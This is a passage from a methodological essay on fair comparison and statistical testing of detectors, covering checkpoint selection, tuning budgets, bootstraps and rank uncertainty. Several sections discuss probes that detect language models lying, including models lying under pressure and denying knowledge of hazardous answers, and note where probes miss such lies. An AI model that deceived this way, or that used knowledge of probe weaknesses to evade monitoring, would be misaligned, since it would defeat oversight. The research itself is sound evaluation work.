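| SIGNET | 74.7 (2) | 70.7 (2) | 71.6 (1) | 69.3 (1) |
| GLADMamba | 73.2 (3) | 69.8 (3) | 63.7 (12) | 63.3 (12) |
| GOOD-D | 72.3 (6) | 67.7 (6) | 67.6 (4) | 66.8 (2) |
| OCGTL | 72.1 (7) | 68.7 (4) | 68.8 (3) | 60.1 (15) |

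CVTGAD and SIGNET are the top two detectors under all three checkpoint rules, although their order changes. That stability depends on the hyperparameters, which UB-GOLD tuned on test labels for both detectors. With default hyperparameters, CVTGAD falls to fourth.

Below the top two, the order is much less stable. For the 12 UB-GOLD detectors, Kendall's τ is 0.76 between the ranking that uses test labels to choose checkpoints and the one that uses normal graphs. It is 0.70 between the two rules that use no test labels, so the audit does not show that using test labels reorders detectors more than any other change of rule would. Changing only the seed gives a τ of 0.85 to 0.94, but the top three still changed in two of three pairs of seeds. Changing both the checkpoint rule and the hyperparameters lowers τ to 0.45.

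Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their average would have added another 2.57 points to the final-checkpoint scores. That is about the gain expected by chance, because the best of three results lies 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the standard deviation between seeds was nearly 3 points.

A second audit, *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer reversal. It compared three detectors that look for anomalous nodes within one large graph, such as fraudulent accounts in a payment network. On a graph called Computers, the researchers' own detector, OUTPOST, beat a rival, NSReg, by 0.014 AUROC when they chose each run's checkpoint on the test data, but lost by 0.014 when they chose it on validation data. Switching between the two selection rules changed the leader on two of the seven graphs where all three detectors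 could run.

When checkpoints were chosen by test score, OUTPOST led on Computers in nine of ten seeds, and the lead was statistically significant. More seeds would not have exposed the problem, because each run's score is the maximum over its checkpoints, and averaging these inflated scores does not remove the inflation.

The inflation also varied by benchmark. For OUTPOST, it was 0.045 to 0.080 on three graphs where small ordinary classes had been relabeled as anomalies, and 0.002 to 0.014 on three graphs with real fraud labels. Three graphs of each kind are too few to show that the origin of the labels caused the difference, but the result is a good reason not to apply the same correction to every leaderboard.

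Choosing checkpoints on test data can also make a component of a detector look more useful than it is. On a graph called Photo, removing two components of OUTPOST lowered AUROC by 0.038 when checkpoints were chosen on test data, but by only 0.015 when they were chosen on validation data. A component that makes the score fluctuate more during training lets the researcher pick a checkpoint with a higher score, even if the component does little for a typical checkpoint.

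### The wording of a training instruction

The largest effect of a researcher's choice on a safety detector comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a study of deception probes by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on short factual statements, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The probes learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. The researchers then varied the instructions, the layer, the set of facts and the tokens the probes read.

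Across 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7 percent, the set of facts 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0 percent and the layer 5.8 percent.

These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. They compared only three layers on Gemma, and including very early layers would probably have increased the layer's share. Adding badly worded instructions would likewise have increased the share for wording. The result is still strong evidence that a comparison of probes has to specify the instructions, which many researchers would treat as a minor detail.

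On a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the probe with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. A rival detector with an AUROC of 0.55 would beat the first probe and lose to the second, although both come from the same method. (Reversing the direction of the first probe would have given 0.626, so most of that gain does not require new instructions.)

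Over ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues used small validation samples, which they excluded from the evaluation, to choose one alternative probe for all ten datasets, and it averaged 0.721. When they instead picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average was 0.797. The 0.032 gain from the first method is a fair estimate of what their selection procedure achieves on these datasets. They correctly call the 0.108 gain from the second a result of "post-hoc oracle analysis".

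The best specialized probe beat the standard one on all ten datasets, but that alone is weak evidence. If the 16 sets of instructions about types of deception were interchangeable with the standard one, the best of the 16 would still win on about nine of the ten datasets.

A better test used half of each dataset to choose a probe and the other half to rank it. The chosen probe ranked first on the second half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance, so some instructions do suit some datasets better. The ranks do not show how much of the 0.108 would remain, because a probe can stay first while its lead shrinks.

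Natarajan and colleagues also argue that users could get such gains in advance if they knew which type of deception to expect. They generated a test set for each of the 16 types, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. This supports their argument, but a language model wrote the test scenarios under instructions to show exactly the named type, and real deception may be harder to classify.

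### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives every detector the same tuning budget, the same data for selection and the same access to labels. Much of the clearest work on this comes from research on domain generalization, where a model trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on another kind, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods and gave each one 20 random draws of hyperparameters for every test domain.

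They also repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include chance variation from the hyperparameter search. Error bars from retraining only the winning settings with new seeds would have left that variation out.

Methods given the same number of trials may still have unequal budgets. Fitting a linear probe to stored activations may take seconds, while fine-tuning a monitor may take hours, and a method with eight hyperparameters needs more trials than a method with one. Researchers can equalize trials or computing time, and should say which they chose. Training length is also part of the budget. On the Photo graph, Hossain and colleagues found OUTPOST and a rival, DEMO, almost tied after 200 passes through the training data, but DEMO led by 0.018 after 400.

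Copying a competing method's score from an earlier paper usually breaks the rule of equal budgets. When Hossain and colleagues reran NSReg with the longer training, its AUROC was 0.037 to 0.097 higher than published on all four graphs with a published score. DEMO scored 0.066 below its published score on one graph and 0.020 above it on another, so there is no standard correction for copied scores.

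Unequal access to labels can also reverse a result. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of two methods from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on all the training data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model to use features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

| Data used to choose hyperparameters | Ordinary training | IRM |
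|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM leads ordinary training by 2.2 points when IRM is tuned on the test domain and ordinary training is tuned on the training domains. When both are tuned on the test domain, the lead is 0.3 points, and it comes entirely from one artificial dataset of colored digits. On the other six datasets, ordinary training leads by 1.8 points on average.

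Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method because a real user would not have that information. They accept oracle results as a diagnostic if the researcher labels them clearly, limits access to the test data and never compares them with results from ordinary selection. In their own oracle experiments, they evaluated each method on the test domain 20 times, once per set of hyperparameters, and did not choose among checkpoints. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the oracle's advantage shrinks when the same choice must be used for several test domains. For detectors, choosing one layer for the whole leaderboard is therefore less biased than choosing a layer for each task, though it still uses test labels.

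Nested selection avoids scoring a detector on the data used to choose its settings. With six tasks, a researcher holds one out, chooses every setting on the other five and scores the resulting detector on the held-out task. Repeating this for each task gives six scores. The chosen settings may differ between rounds, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including tuning, rather than one finished detector.

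If the claim is only about new items from the same tasks, the researcher can split the items instead, keeping related items in the same part. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes reserving one whole environment for selection, which takes less computation. All these designs fail if the researcher looks at the final scores, changes the procedure and runs it again, because the test data have then influenced the choice.

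Tuning on proper validation data can still lead to a poor choice. Hossain and colleagues tuned on validation scores from three seeds and treated differences below 0.002 as ties, but the standard error of a difference was 0.004 to 0.008. When they retested three of the settings that had beaten the defaults, using ten seeds, one was still better, one lost its advantage and one was worse than the default on nine of the ten seeds.

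They suggest keeping the default unless the gain exceeds one standard error. The setting that turned out worse had gained 0.0057 on a graph where the typical standard error was 0.0038, so it might well have met that threshold. Retesting the chosen setting with new seeds is safer.

### When tuning is part of the method

Researchers can defend heavy tuning as part of the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz largely agree, since they regard a training method as incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. A detector that gains a lot from tuning may be the right choice for someone who will tune it, and comparing all methods at their default settings would mostly reward those with the best defaults.

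Tuning is legitimate when the researcher specifies the procedure, uses only data that users will also have, and gives rival methods a comparable tuning budget. An organization can write instructions aimed at catching lies told under pressure, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend. It can also use labelled examples to choose a layer, if it will have such examples in practice.

If a researcher tries ten versions of a detector and keeps the best, the search may well be part of the method, but the winner still needs a new test to replace the score used to choose it. Comparing a carefully tuned detector with an untuned rival is also unfair, because the difference reflects both the quality of the methods and the effort spent tuning each.

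Informal tuning is harder to equalize. Researchers know their own method best and often improve it over months through small changes that papers don't report as trials. If the developers of a competing detector tune it themselves, on the same validation data and before anyone sees the test results, both methods are tuned with similar expertise.

Publishing default and tuned results side by side also helps, because some users will not tune. In Lu and Yan's audit, OCGTL ranks third with tuned hyperparameters and fifteenth with defaults when normal graphs determine the checkpoint. Its tuned score benefited from test labels, so a user without labelled anomalies can probably expect a score between 60.1 and 68.8.

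## Testing a difference and putting uncertainty on a rank

Two detectors with the same tuning budget will almost always differ in average score, and someone then has to decide whether the difference supports recommending one over the other. In the invented example from "Tasks and monitored models as samples", A's AUROC minus B's was +0.08, +0.05, +0.03, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.05 on six tasks, so A led by 0.02 on average.

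### Tests on six gaps

The simplest analysis treats the six gaps as a sample of the gaps on all tasks of that kind. Their standard deviation is 0.046, so their average has a standard error of 0.046/√6, or 0.019. With six results, the 95 percent interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average, from −0.028 to +0.068. The data are compatible with anything from a modest lead for B to a large lead for A.

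This t interval assumes that the tasks are independent and the gaps are normally distributed. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) warned that normality can't be checked with only a few datasets, that a gap of 0.02 may not mean the same thing on an easy dataset and a hard one, and that one extreme result can outweigh the rest.

The sign-flip test does not assume that the gaps are normally distributed. If A and B were equally good, a gap of a given size on any task would be equally likely to favor either method, so reversing the signs of any of the six gaps would give an equally likely table. There are 2⁶, or 64, ways to choose the signs, and in 24 of them the average gap is at least 0.02 above or below zero. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the methods were equal, is 24/64, or 0.375.

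The sign test uses only the number of wins. A won four of six tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.69. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the gaps, but only as ranks. It ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's. Demšar recommends it for comparing two methods because a single huge gap counts only as the largest rank. Johnston and colleagues' activation detector beat their attribution detector on six of nine datasets but lost on one by 0.444. A t-test on those nine gaps gives a p-value of 0.89, and the Wilcoxon test gives 0.30. Neither result is significant, but the outlier affects the t-test much more.

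With few tasks, even a perfect record may not be significant. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all five of five tasks in 2 cases out of 32, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0625. For six wins out of six, it is 0.031. The sign-flip and Wilcoxon tests have the same minimum p-values. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5 percent level, apparently because it uses a normal approximation, which sets the threshold slightly too low here.

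Some researchers count a win on a dataset only if it is statistically significant on that dataset. Demšar argues against this with the extreme case of a method A that beats method B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Luck would be a very poor explanation for 1,000 wins out of 1,000.

### Runs, items and tasks in one bootstrap

A hierarchical bootstrap imitates repeating the whole study. Suppose researchers trained each method several times on every task and tested both methods on the same items. They can then calculate an interval as follows:

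1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the study. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, draw A's runs with replacement, and separately draw B's.
3. For each drawn task, draw groups of related items with replacement, and use the same draw for every run of both methods.
4. Recompute each drawn run's AUROC on those items, average over the runs of each method, and subtract B's average from A's.
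5. Average these gaps over the drawn tasks and store the result.
6. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the stored results is the interval.

If the same trained copies score every task, the researchers should draw the runs once per repetition and use that draw for all the tasks. If the claim covers only these tasks, they should use each task once instead of resampling the tasks.

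Resampling related items as a group requires deciding which items are related. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied sensor data from people's homes and had 87 records from 44 shared households. Because people in the same home shared one stream of sensor data, the researchers kept one record per home and resampled households.

This procedure pairs tasks and items because both methods are tested on the same ones. Runs usually aren't paired, even when their seed numbers match. Seed 3 may set the order of the training examples for a probe and the starting weights for a fine-tuned monitor, which are unrelated choices. Runs with the same seed number are paired only if they share a random choice, such as the split between training and test data. In that case, researchers should draw the runs as pairs, because drawing them separately would discard the correlation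 and usually make the interval too wide.

Ignoring the levels can make an interval far too narrow. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the variance of an average over *m* seeds, *K* environments per seed and *N* trajectories per environment:

variance = σ²<sub>seed</sub>/*m* + σ²<sub>env</sub>/(*mK*) + σ²<sub>traj</sub>/(*mKN*)

A bootstrap that draws individual trajectories from one pool divides all three variances by *mKN*. In a made-up example with 10 environments and 20 trajectories in each, this makes the seed term 200 times too small.

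A bootstrap called "hierarchical" may not resample every level. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a "hierarchical paired bootstrap" across tasks and seeds, but the procedure resamples only test items and averages over the same runs each time. It then pools the differences from all the tasks into one distribution. The spread of that distribution mostly reflects how much the tasks differ. A standard error should shrink toward zero as researchers add tasks, but this spread would not.

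Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured how often such intervals contain the true gap between two methods. They simulated pairs of equally good methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and tested every run on the same 4,000 items. When the AUROC's standard deviation across seeds was 0.01, 95 percent intervals made by resampling only the items contained the true gap about 53 percent of the time, and adding runs did not help. Resampling both runs and items raised this to 83.5 percent with two runs per method and 94 to 95 percent with five to eight.

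The shortfall with two runs arises because resampling *n* values gives an estimate of the variance of their average that is, on average, only (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, or half when *n* is 2. When item noise is negligible, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two methods with two runs each contains zero only if the ranges of their results overlap, which happens two times in three for equally good methods.

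The procedure can also make intervals too wide. When seeds had little effect, Knopov and Shvai's intervals contained the true value 98 to 100 percent of the time, because drawing runs and items separately counts some of the item noise more than once. Drawing tasks also counts noise more than once, since each task's observed gap already contains noise from its runs and items.

### Why four tasks are too few to resample

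If method A leads method B on all four tasks of a small benchmark, even by tiny margins, A's average lead is positive in every resample of those tasks. A confidence interval built by resampling only the tasks must then exclude zero. But if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still lead on all four tasks one time in eight, so a nominal 5 percent test would give a false positive at least 12.5 percent of the time.

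The bootstrap resamples only the observed gaps, so with four tasks it cannot represent a fifth on which B wins easily. It also understates the variance by a quarter and does not account for the uncertainty in estimating a spread from four results. If the gaps are normally distributed, its 95 percent interval contains the true average only about 81 percent of the time. Resampling runs and items as well widens the interval, but by an amount unrelated to how the methods would perform on other tasks.

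Six tasks are better but still few. Resampling the tasks in the invented table gives an interval of roughly −0.014 to +0.052, about a third narrower than the t interval.

For a leaderboard with few tasks, the t interval over tasks is the better default. It also accounts for noise from runs and items, provided that each task has its own runs and items. With four tasks, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side, which is usually too wide to rank the methods. The hierarchical bootstrap is more useful when a leaderboard has dozens of tasks, or when the claim concerns a fixed set of tasks and each method has at least five runs.

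### A significant result that depended on three seeds

In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026), the result of one comparison depended on whether the analysis included seeds or averaged over them. The paper audits how the choice of scoring rules affects the ranking of systems that extract relationships between people, places and other entities from documents. The researchers registered three main comparisons in a time-stamped document before the analysis, although some training runs already existed.

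Lu and colleagues measured how much the way a system sets its decision threshold affects F1 on HacRED, a Chinese dataset. They averaged over three training runs and resampled the documents. The effect was +0.015, with a 95 percent interval of 0.003 to 0.027 and a p-value of 0.011 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The three runs gave +0.031, +0.031 and −0.017. Resampling documents measures how precisely the study estimated the average of those three runs, but not how much a fourth might differ. A t interval over the three runs extends from −0.054 to +0.084. Lu and colleagues report that their interval, which accounts for variation between seeds, contained zero with five seeds and excluded it with eight or more. They rightly call the result preliminary. The eight-seed figure offers little reassurance about F1, because it comes from a related statistic that was negative for 13 of 15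 seeds.

In another of the three comparisons, the runs gave differences of +0.040, +0.034 and +0.041. The interval for this comparison also came from resampling documents and left out seeds, but that did little harm because the runs had similar results.

### The chance that A beats B in one run

A p-value does not measure how large a difference is. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) proposes a rule based on the probability that method A outscores method B in a single run. A researcher trains both methods on *k* random data splits, pairs the runs by split, and calculates the fraction of pairs in which A scores higher. Bootstrapping the pairs gives a confidence interval for that probability. The researcher concludes that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. The first condition is meant to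 guard against noise, and the second to rule out differences too small to matter.

They compared this rule with common practice in simulations based on five machine learning tasks:

| Rule for declaring A better | False claims | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by about 2 standard deviations in one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| A leads by the same amount on average over 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
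| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The averaging rule requires a lead of two standard deviations, which matched the average improvement in published results. It misses so many real differences because this lead is much larger than the gap its replacement requires. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation *s*, a 75 percent chance of winning a single comparison corresponds to a true gap of about 0.95*s*.

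That conversion also shows a weakness in the rule, because whether a gap counts as meaningful depends on how noisy training is, not on how useful the gap is. Two nearly deterministic probes that differ by 0.001 AUROC would pass, because the better one wins every time. A detector with a true lead of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 wins only 64 percent of single comparisons, so with enough runs it would fail the rule, even if a lead of 0.01 were valuable to the user. Using few runs causes another problem. If A wins all five pairs, every resample also shows five wins, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 1.

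Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many random choices as possible, especially the data split, since varying only the starting weights leaves the runs highly correlated. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much repeated splits help. The variance of an average over *K* splits is

variance = *σ*²/*K* + *τ*(*K* − 1)/*K*

where *σ*² is the variance from one split and *τ* is the covariance between splits, which exists because they reuse the same data. No number of splits reduces the variance below *τ*. A standard approximation implies that with a fifth of the data held out for testing, most of the benefit arrives by the fifth split. In their experiments it kept growing, and on real data 20 splits were worth up to about 11 times as much test data. That is good news for anyone with a few hundred labelled lies. Eve and colleagues confine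 the result to single datasets, and a comparison across several needs other methods.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, approached the problem from the reader's side. They extended a model by Christodoulou and colleagues that estimates the probability that a published winner is actually no better than the loser. That earlier work put the probability above 5 percent in 86 percent of medical imaging papers on classification and 53 percent of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image). It counted only noise from the test cases. Sanchez and colleagues added the variance between seeds. For segmentation, the model is

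P(false claim) = *F*((*m*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>A</sub>) / √(SE² + *δ*<sub>A</sub>² + *δ*<sub>B</sub>²))

where *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the published averages, with A ahead, SE is the standard error of the gap from the test cases, *δ* is each method's standard deviation across seeds, and *F* is the cumulative t distribution.

A larger test set reduces only SE. With *δ* at 0.01 for both methods, a published lead of one percentage point has a 24 percent chance of being false even with unlimited test cases. The lead must exceed 2.3 points for that chance to fall below 5 percent, and Sanchez and colleagues say that in practice it must exceed 3 points.

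Those thresholds apply to one run of each method. If each published figure is an average of five runs, *δ*² should be divided by five, and the minimum lead falls to about 1 point. A claim about two finished copies about to be deployed should also leave out the seed term. Sanchez and colleagues took *δ* from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, where standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and they expect it to be smaller on larger datasets. The model works best as a quick check on a paper that reports single runs.

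### More than two detectors

A board with eight detectors allows 28 pairwise comparisons, and if all eight were equal, a few pairs could easily look different by chance. Demšar's remedy begins with the Friedman test. A researcher ranks the *k* methods on each of *N* tasks and averages each method's ranks to get *R*<sub>j</sub>. The statistic is

χ² = [12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1))] × [Σ *R*<sub>j</sub>² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

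The Friedman statistic is large when the methods' average ranks differ more than would be expected if every order were equally likely on every task. The test assumes that the tasks are independent, but it doesn't require scores to be comparable across tasks. The usual approximation to the statistic's distribution needs more than ten tasks and more than five methods, and smaller studies need exact tables.

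If the Friedman test is significant, two methods count as different when their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference:

CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*))

For eight methods at the 5 percent level, *q* is 3.031. Ivanova and colleagues compared eight methods on seven tasks, so the critical difference would be 4.0 ranks on a scale from 1 to 8. Lowering it to one rank would take about 110 tasks.

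Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that the verdict of such a test on methods A and B depends on which other methods are in the table. In one of their examples, A and B each win ten of 20 datasets by the same margin, so any direct comparison gives a p-value of 1. Adding three other methods makes the difference between A and B significant, because two of the added methods outrank A even where A does well. The same effect appears in real data from 54 datasets, where one pair of classifiers differed significantly in seven of the ten possible groups of four that contained them.

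Ranking methods together can favor the researchers who choose which methods to include. If they enter their new probe along with several weaker versions of it, the new probe drops one place when a rival method beats it on a task. But when the new probe wins, the rival may also fall below all the weaker versions and drop several places. Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods directly with a sign or Wilcoxon test, then correcting for the number of comparisons.

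Holm's correction is a good way to limit false claims when testing several differences. A researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Only the differences before that point count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false claim at or below 5 percent, however the comparisons depend on one another, as long as each p-value is valid.

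It has low power on a small leaderboard. The table shows how many comparisons a researcher can make before a win in every case stops being significant under a sign, sign-flip or Wilcoxon test.

| Tasks | Smallest possible two-sided p-value | Most comparisons Holm's correction allows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
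| 11 | 0.0010 | 51 |

Comparing all 28 pairs of detectors on seven tasks could not produce a significant result, even if one detector won on every task. Choosing a single comparison in advance avoids most of this loss of statistical power.

The correction also depends on which comparisons are grouped together. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which compares methods for predicting how coding agents will perform, treats each experiment's table as one family, with 12, 4, 2 or 6 comparisons. Stating the family is good practice, but for most of those experiments the p-values come from resampling 20 random splits of the same data. More splits would shrink the p-values without adding any evidence, and Holm's correction does not fix p-values that are too small to begin with.

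Bouthillier and colleagues point out that tests across datasets have very little power with the three to five datasets that most papers use. They describe an alternative from Dror and colleagues, which accepts a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for the number of datasets. This works with few datasets because the evidence in each test comes from the items within a dataset. For the same reason, the result supports a claim about those datasets but not about new ones.

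### Bayesian models and negligible differences

A Bayesian multilevel model gives probabilities for the size of the gap. It assumes that each task has its own true gap, drawn from a distribution common to all tasks. It treats each observed gap as the true gap plus noise from runs and items. The researcher also chooses a range of differences too small to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses ±0.01 in accuracy and says that no choice of limits is uniquely correct.

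A simple version for the invented six-task table treats the gaps as normally distributed, ignores the separate noise in each one, and starts with no preference about the average or the spread. With a negligible range of ±0.01 AUROC, it gives these probabilities:

| | A better | Difference negligible | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Next single task | 58% | 14% | 28% |

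The bottom row is more useful to someone with one new task, and it is much less favorable to A. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on these methods, also predicts the result on the next unseen dataset. Its full model uses each dataset's average, spread and correlation between overlapping training sets. Fitting it to 5,400 results from 54 datasets took about three minutes.

With few tasks, the weakest part of the analysis is the prior, the distribution that the researcher assumes before seeing the data. Five or six gaps contain little information about how much gaps vary, so a prior that favors small variation can produce a confident answer on its own. Repeating the analysis with two or three reasonable priors shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

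### Why overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

Two detectors can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though readers often call such a result a tie. Suppose two detectors have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 on the same items, each with a standard error of 0.032 (invented numbers). Their 95 percent intervals, 0.84 to 0.96 and 0.79 to 0.91, overlap. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which the separate intervals leave out, a paired comparison reduces the standard error of the gap to 0.020, and the gap of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.01. Even with independent errors, two intervals of equal width can overlap slightly while the gap is significant.

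The right interval to examine is the one for the gap between two methods, but an interval that contains zero does not establish a tie. To claim practical equality, a researcher fixes a margin in advance and checks whether the 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin of zero. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each direction. For the invented six-task table, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.018 to +0.058. It contains zero and extends beyond a margin of 0.01 on both sides, so the results establish neither a difference nor practical equality.

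Showing that two methods perform equally well can take more runs than a study has. Knopov and Shvai reanalyzed a comparison of two ways of training an image model that also detects unfamiliar images. The two average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but each method had only two runs. Given the spread between runs, the study had about a 3 percent chance of showing that the methods were equal to within 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, the study would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80 percent chance. That estimate is very rough, because the spread was measured from only two runs per method.

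### From scores to ranks

A detector's score can be precise while its rank is almost unknown. If 20 detectors have true AUROCs between 0.900 and 0.905, a standard error of 0.005 is small enough for most uses of the individual scores, but it leaves the order close to random. Ranks can also be reliable when scores are imprecise, if noise moves all the scores up or down together.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty in the ranks of 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew tasks at random, re-ranked the systems and recorded how often each system took each place. The two systems tied for first place, with scores of 79.2 percent, came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-place system came first in 26.4 percent. The middle 80 percent of the leaders' ranks ran from first to sixth.

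Each draw contained only 268 tasks, because the ordinary bootstrap fails for ranks when systems are truly tied. If one tied system happened to score slightly higher in the original data, full-size draws would carry over that advantage. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh such accidental gaps, but they also blur small real differences, so the rank intervals are probably somewhat too wide. The method's guarantees also apply only as the number of tasks becomes large, so it is unsuitable for a leaderboard with seven tasks.

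Xu and colleagues group systems into tiers, starting from the top. A system joins the current tier if its rank interval shares at least one rank with the interval of every system already in it. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 systems. Tiers are a fairer summary than a numbered list, but a tier boundary can fall between two systems that the data cannot separate. A rule for declaring ties can also declare too many. Lu and colleagues tested one such rule on two machine translation datasets. Its ties covered all 14 reversals caused by a change in scoring rules, but 66 percent of the ties on one dataset and 88 percent on the other were false.

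Confidence sets for ranks are based on pairwise differences. *csranks* (2024), which describes a statistics package, explains the method by Mogstad and colleagues. To find the possible ranks of detector A among *k* detectors, a researcher calculates an interval for the gap between A and each rival, making the intervals wide enough that they all contain the true gaps at the same time in 95 percent of cases. If *b* rivals are clearly better than A and *w* are clearly worse, A's rank lies between 1 + *b* and *k* − *w*. For example, on a hypothetical leaderboard of eight detectors, one that is clearly worse than one rival and clearly better than two could rank anywhere from second to sixth.

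A confidence set for one detector's rank is narrower than sets that must hold for all detectors at once. The package also calculates which detectors could be among the top few. Small samples are again the main weakness. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes that sets built from bootstrap intervals have the stated coverage only in large samples. With sign tests on seven tasks and eight detectors, the valid set for every detector would run from first to eighth.

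### Rank agreement with four methods and three seeds

Researchers sometimes defend a ranking by showing that another seed gives a similar order. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of methods ranked. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one sparse autoencoder design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. Sparse autoencoders translate a model's activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

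On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. If winners were random, this would happen 37.5 percent of the time, or on about 13 metrics, which is more than the nine observed. Chanin makes the same point and treats the count as an illustration, not as independent evidence. On another nine metrics, all three seeds produced the same winner, compared with about two expected by chance, so some of the metrics do appear to carry a real signal.

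Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is also hard to interpret with four methods. It can take only 11 values, and swapping two neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Two random orders of four methods agree perfectly one time in 24, so for a single pair of seeds only perfect agreement is significant, even in a one-sided test. Several metrics had a negative average correlation across the three pairs of seeds, down to −0.40. Random orders would give a negative average about 55 percent of the time, so these averages show only that no consistent ranking is detectable, not that the ranking reverses between seeds.

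Perfect agreement among all three seeds is much stronger evidence, since random orders would produce it once in 576 cases. It occurred on four metrics, all basic measures such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

The scores are more informative than the ranks. Chanin divided each metric's variance into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during training. For seven metrics, differences between variants made up more than 20 percent of the total. A share that large occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations with no real differences. For 15 metrics, the share was below 10 percent, too small to distinguish from noise. A rank correlation cannot separate real differences from noise in this way, because it counts a swap between two nearly identical methods as much as a swap between two that are far apart.

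## Claims that a result transfers to another benchmark

Even a ranking based on many seeds and thousands of items describes only performance on the benchmark used. People who cite the ranking are usually interested in other data. When they write that a result "transfers", they may mean any of four things.

| What may transfer | Test on the new benchmark |
|---|---|
| The ranking of items | AUROC |
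| The threshold | True-positive and false-positive rates at the old threshold |
| One detector's lead over another | Difference between their scores on the same items |
| Usefulness when positives are rare | Precision at a realistic share of positives |

A good AUROC on new data doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on statements paired with honest and deceptive instructions, then tested it on lies in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.936, so most of the lies scored above most honest answers in the same dataset. But at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

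### What a transfer claim assumes

Results on a new benchmark support a claim about transfer only under four premises:

1. Nobody used the new benchmark's labels to tune or select the detector.
2. The label means the same thing on both benchmarks.
3. A detector of the same kind can learn the new benchmark from that benchmark's own data.
4. The evidence comes from more than one new benchmark.

The first premise rules out scores inflated by tuning on test labels, which can happen even if all of a probe's weights were learned from other data.

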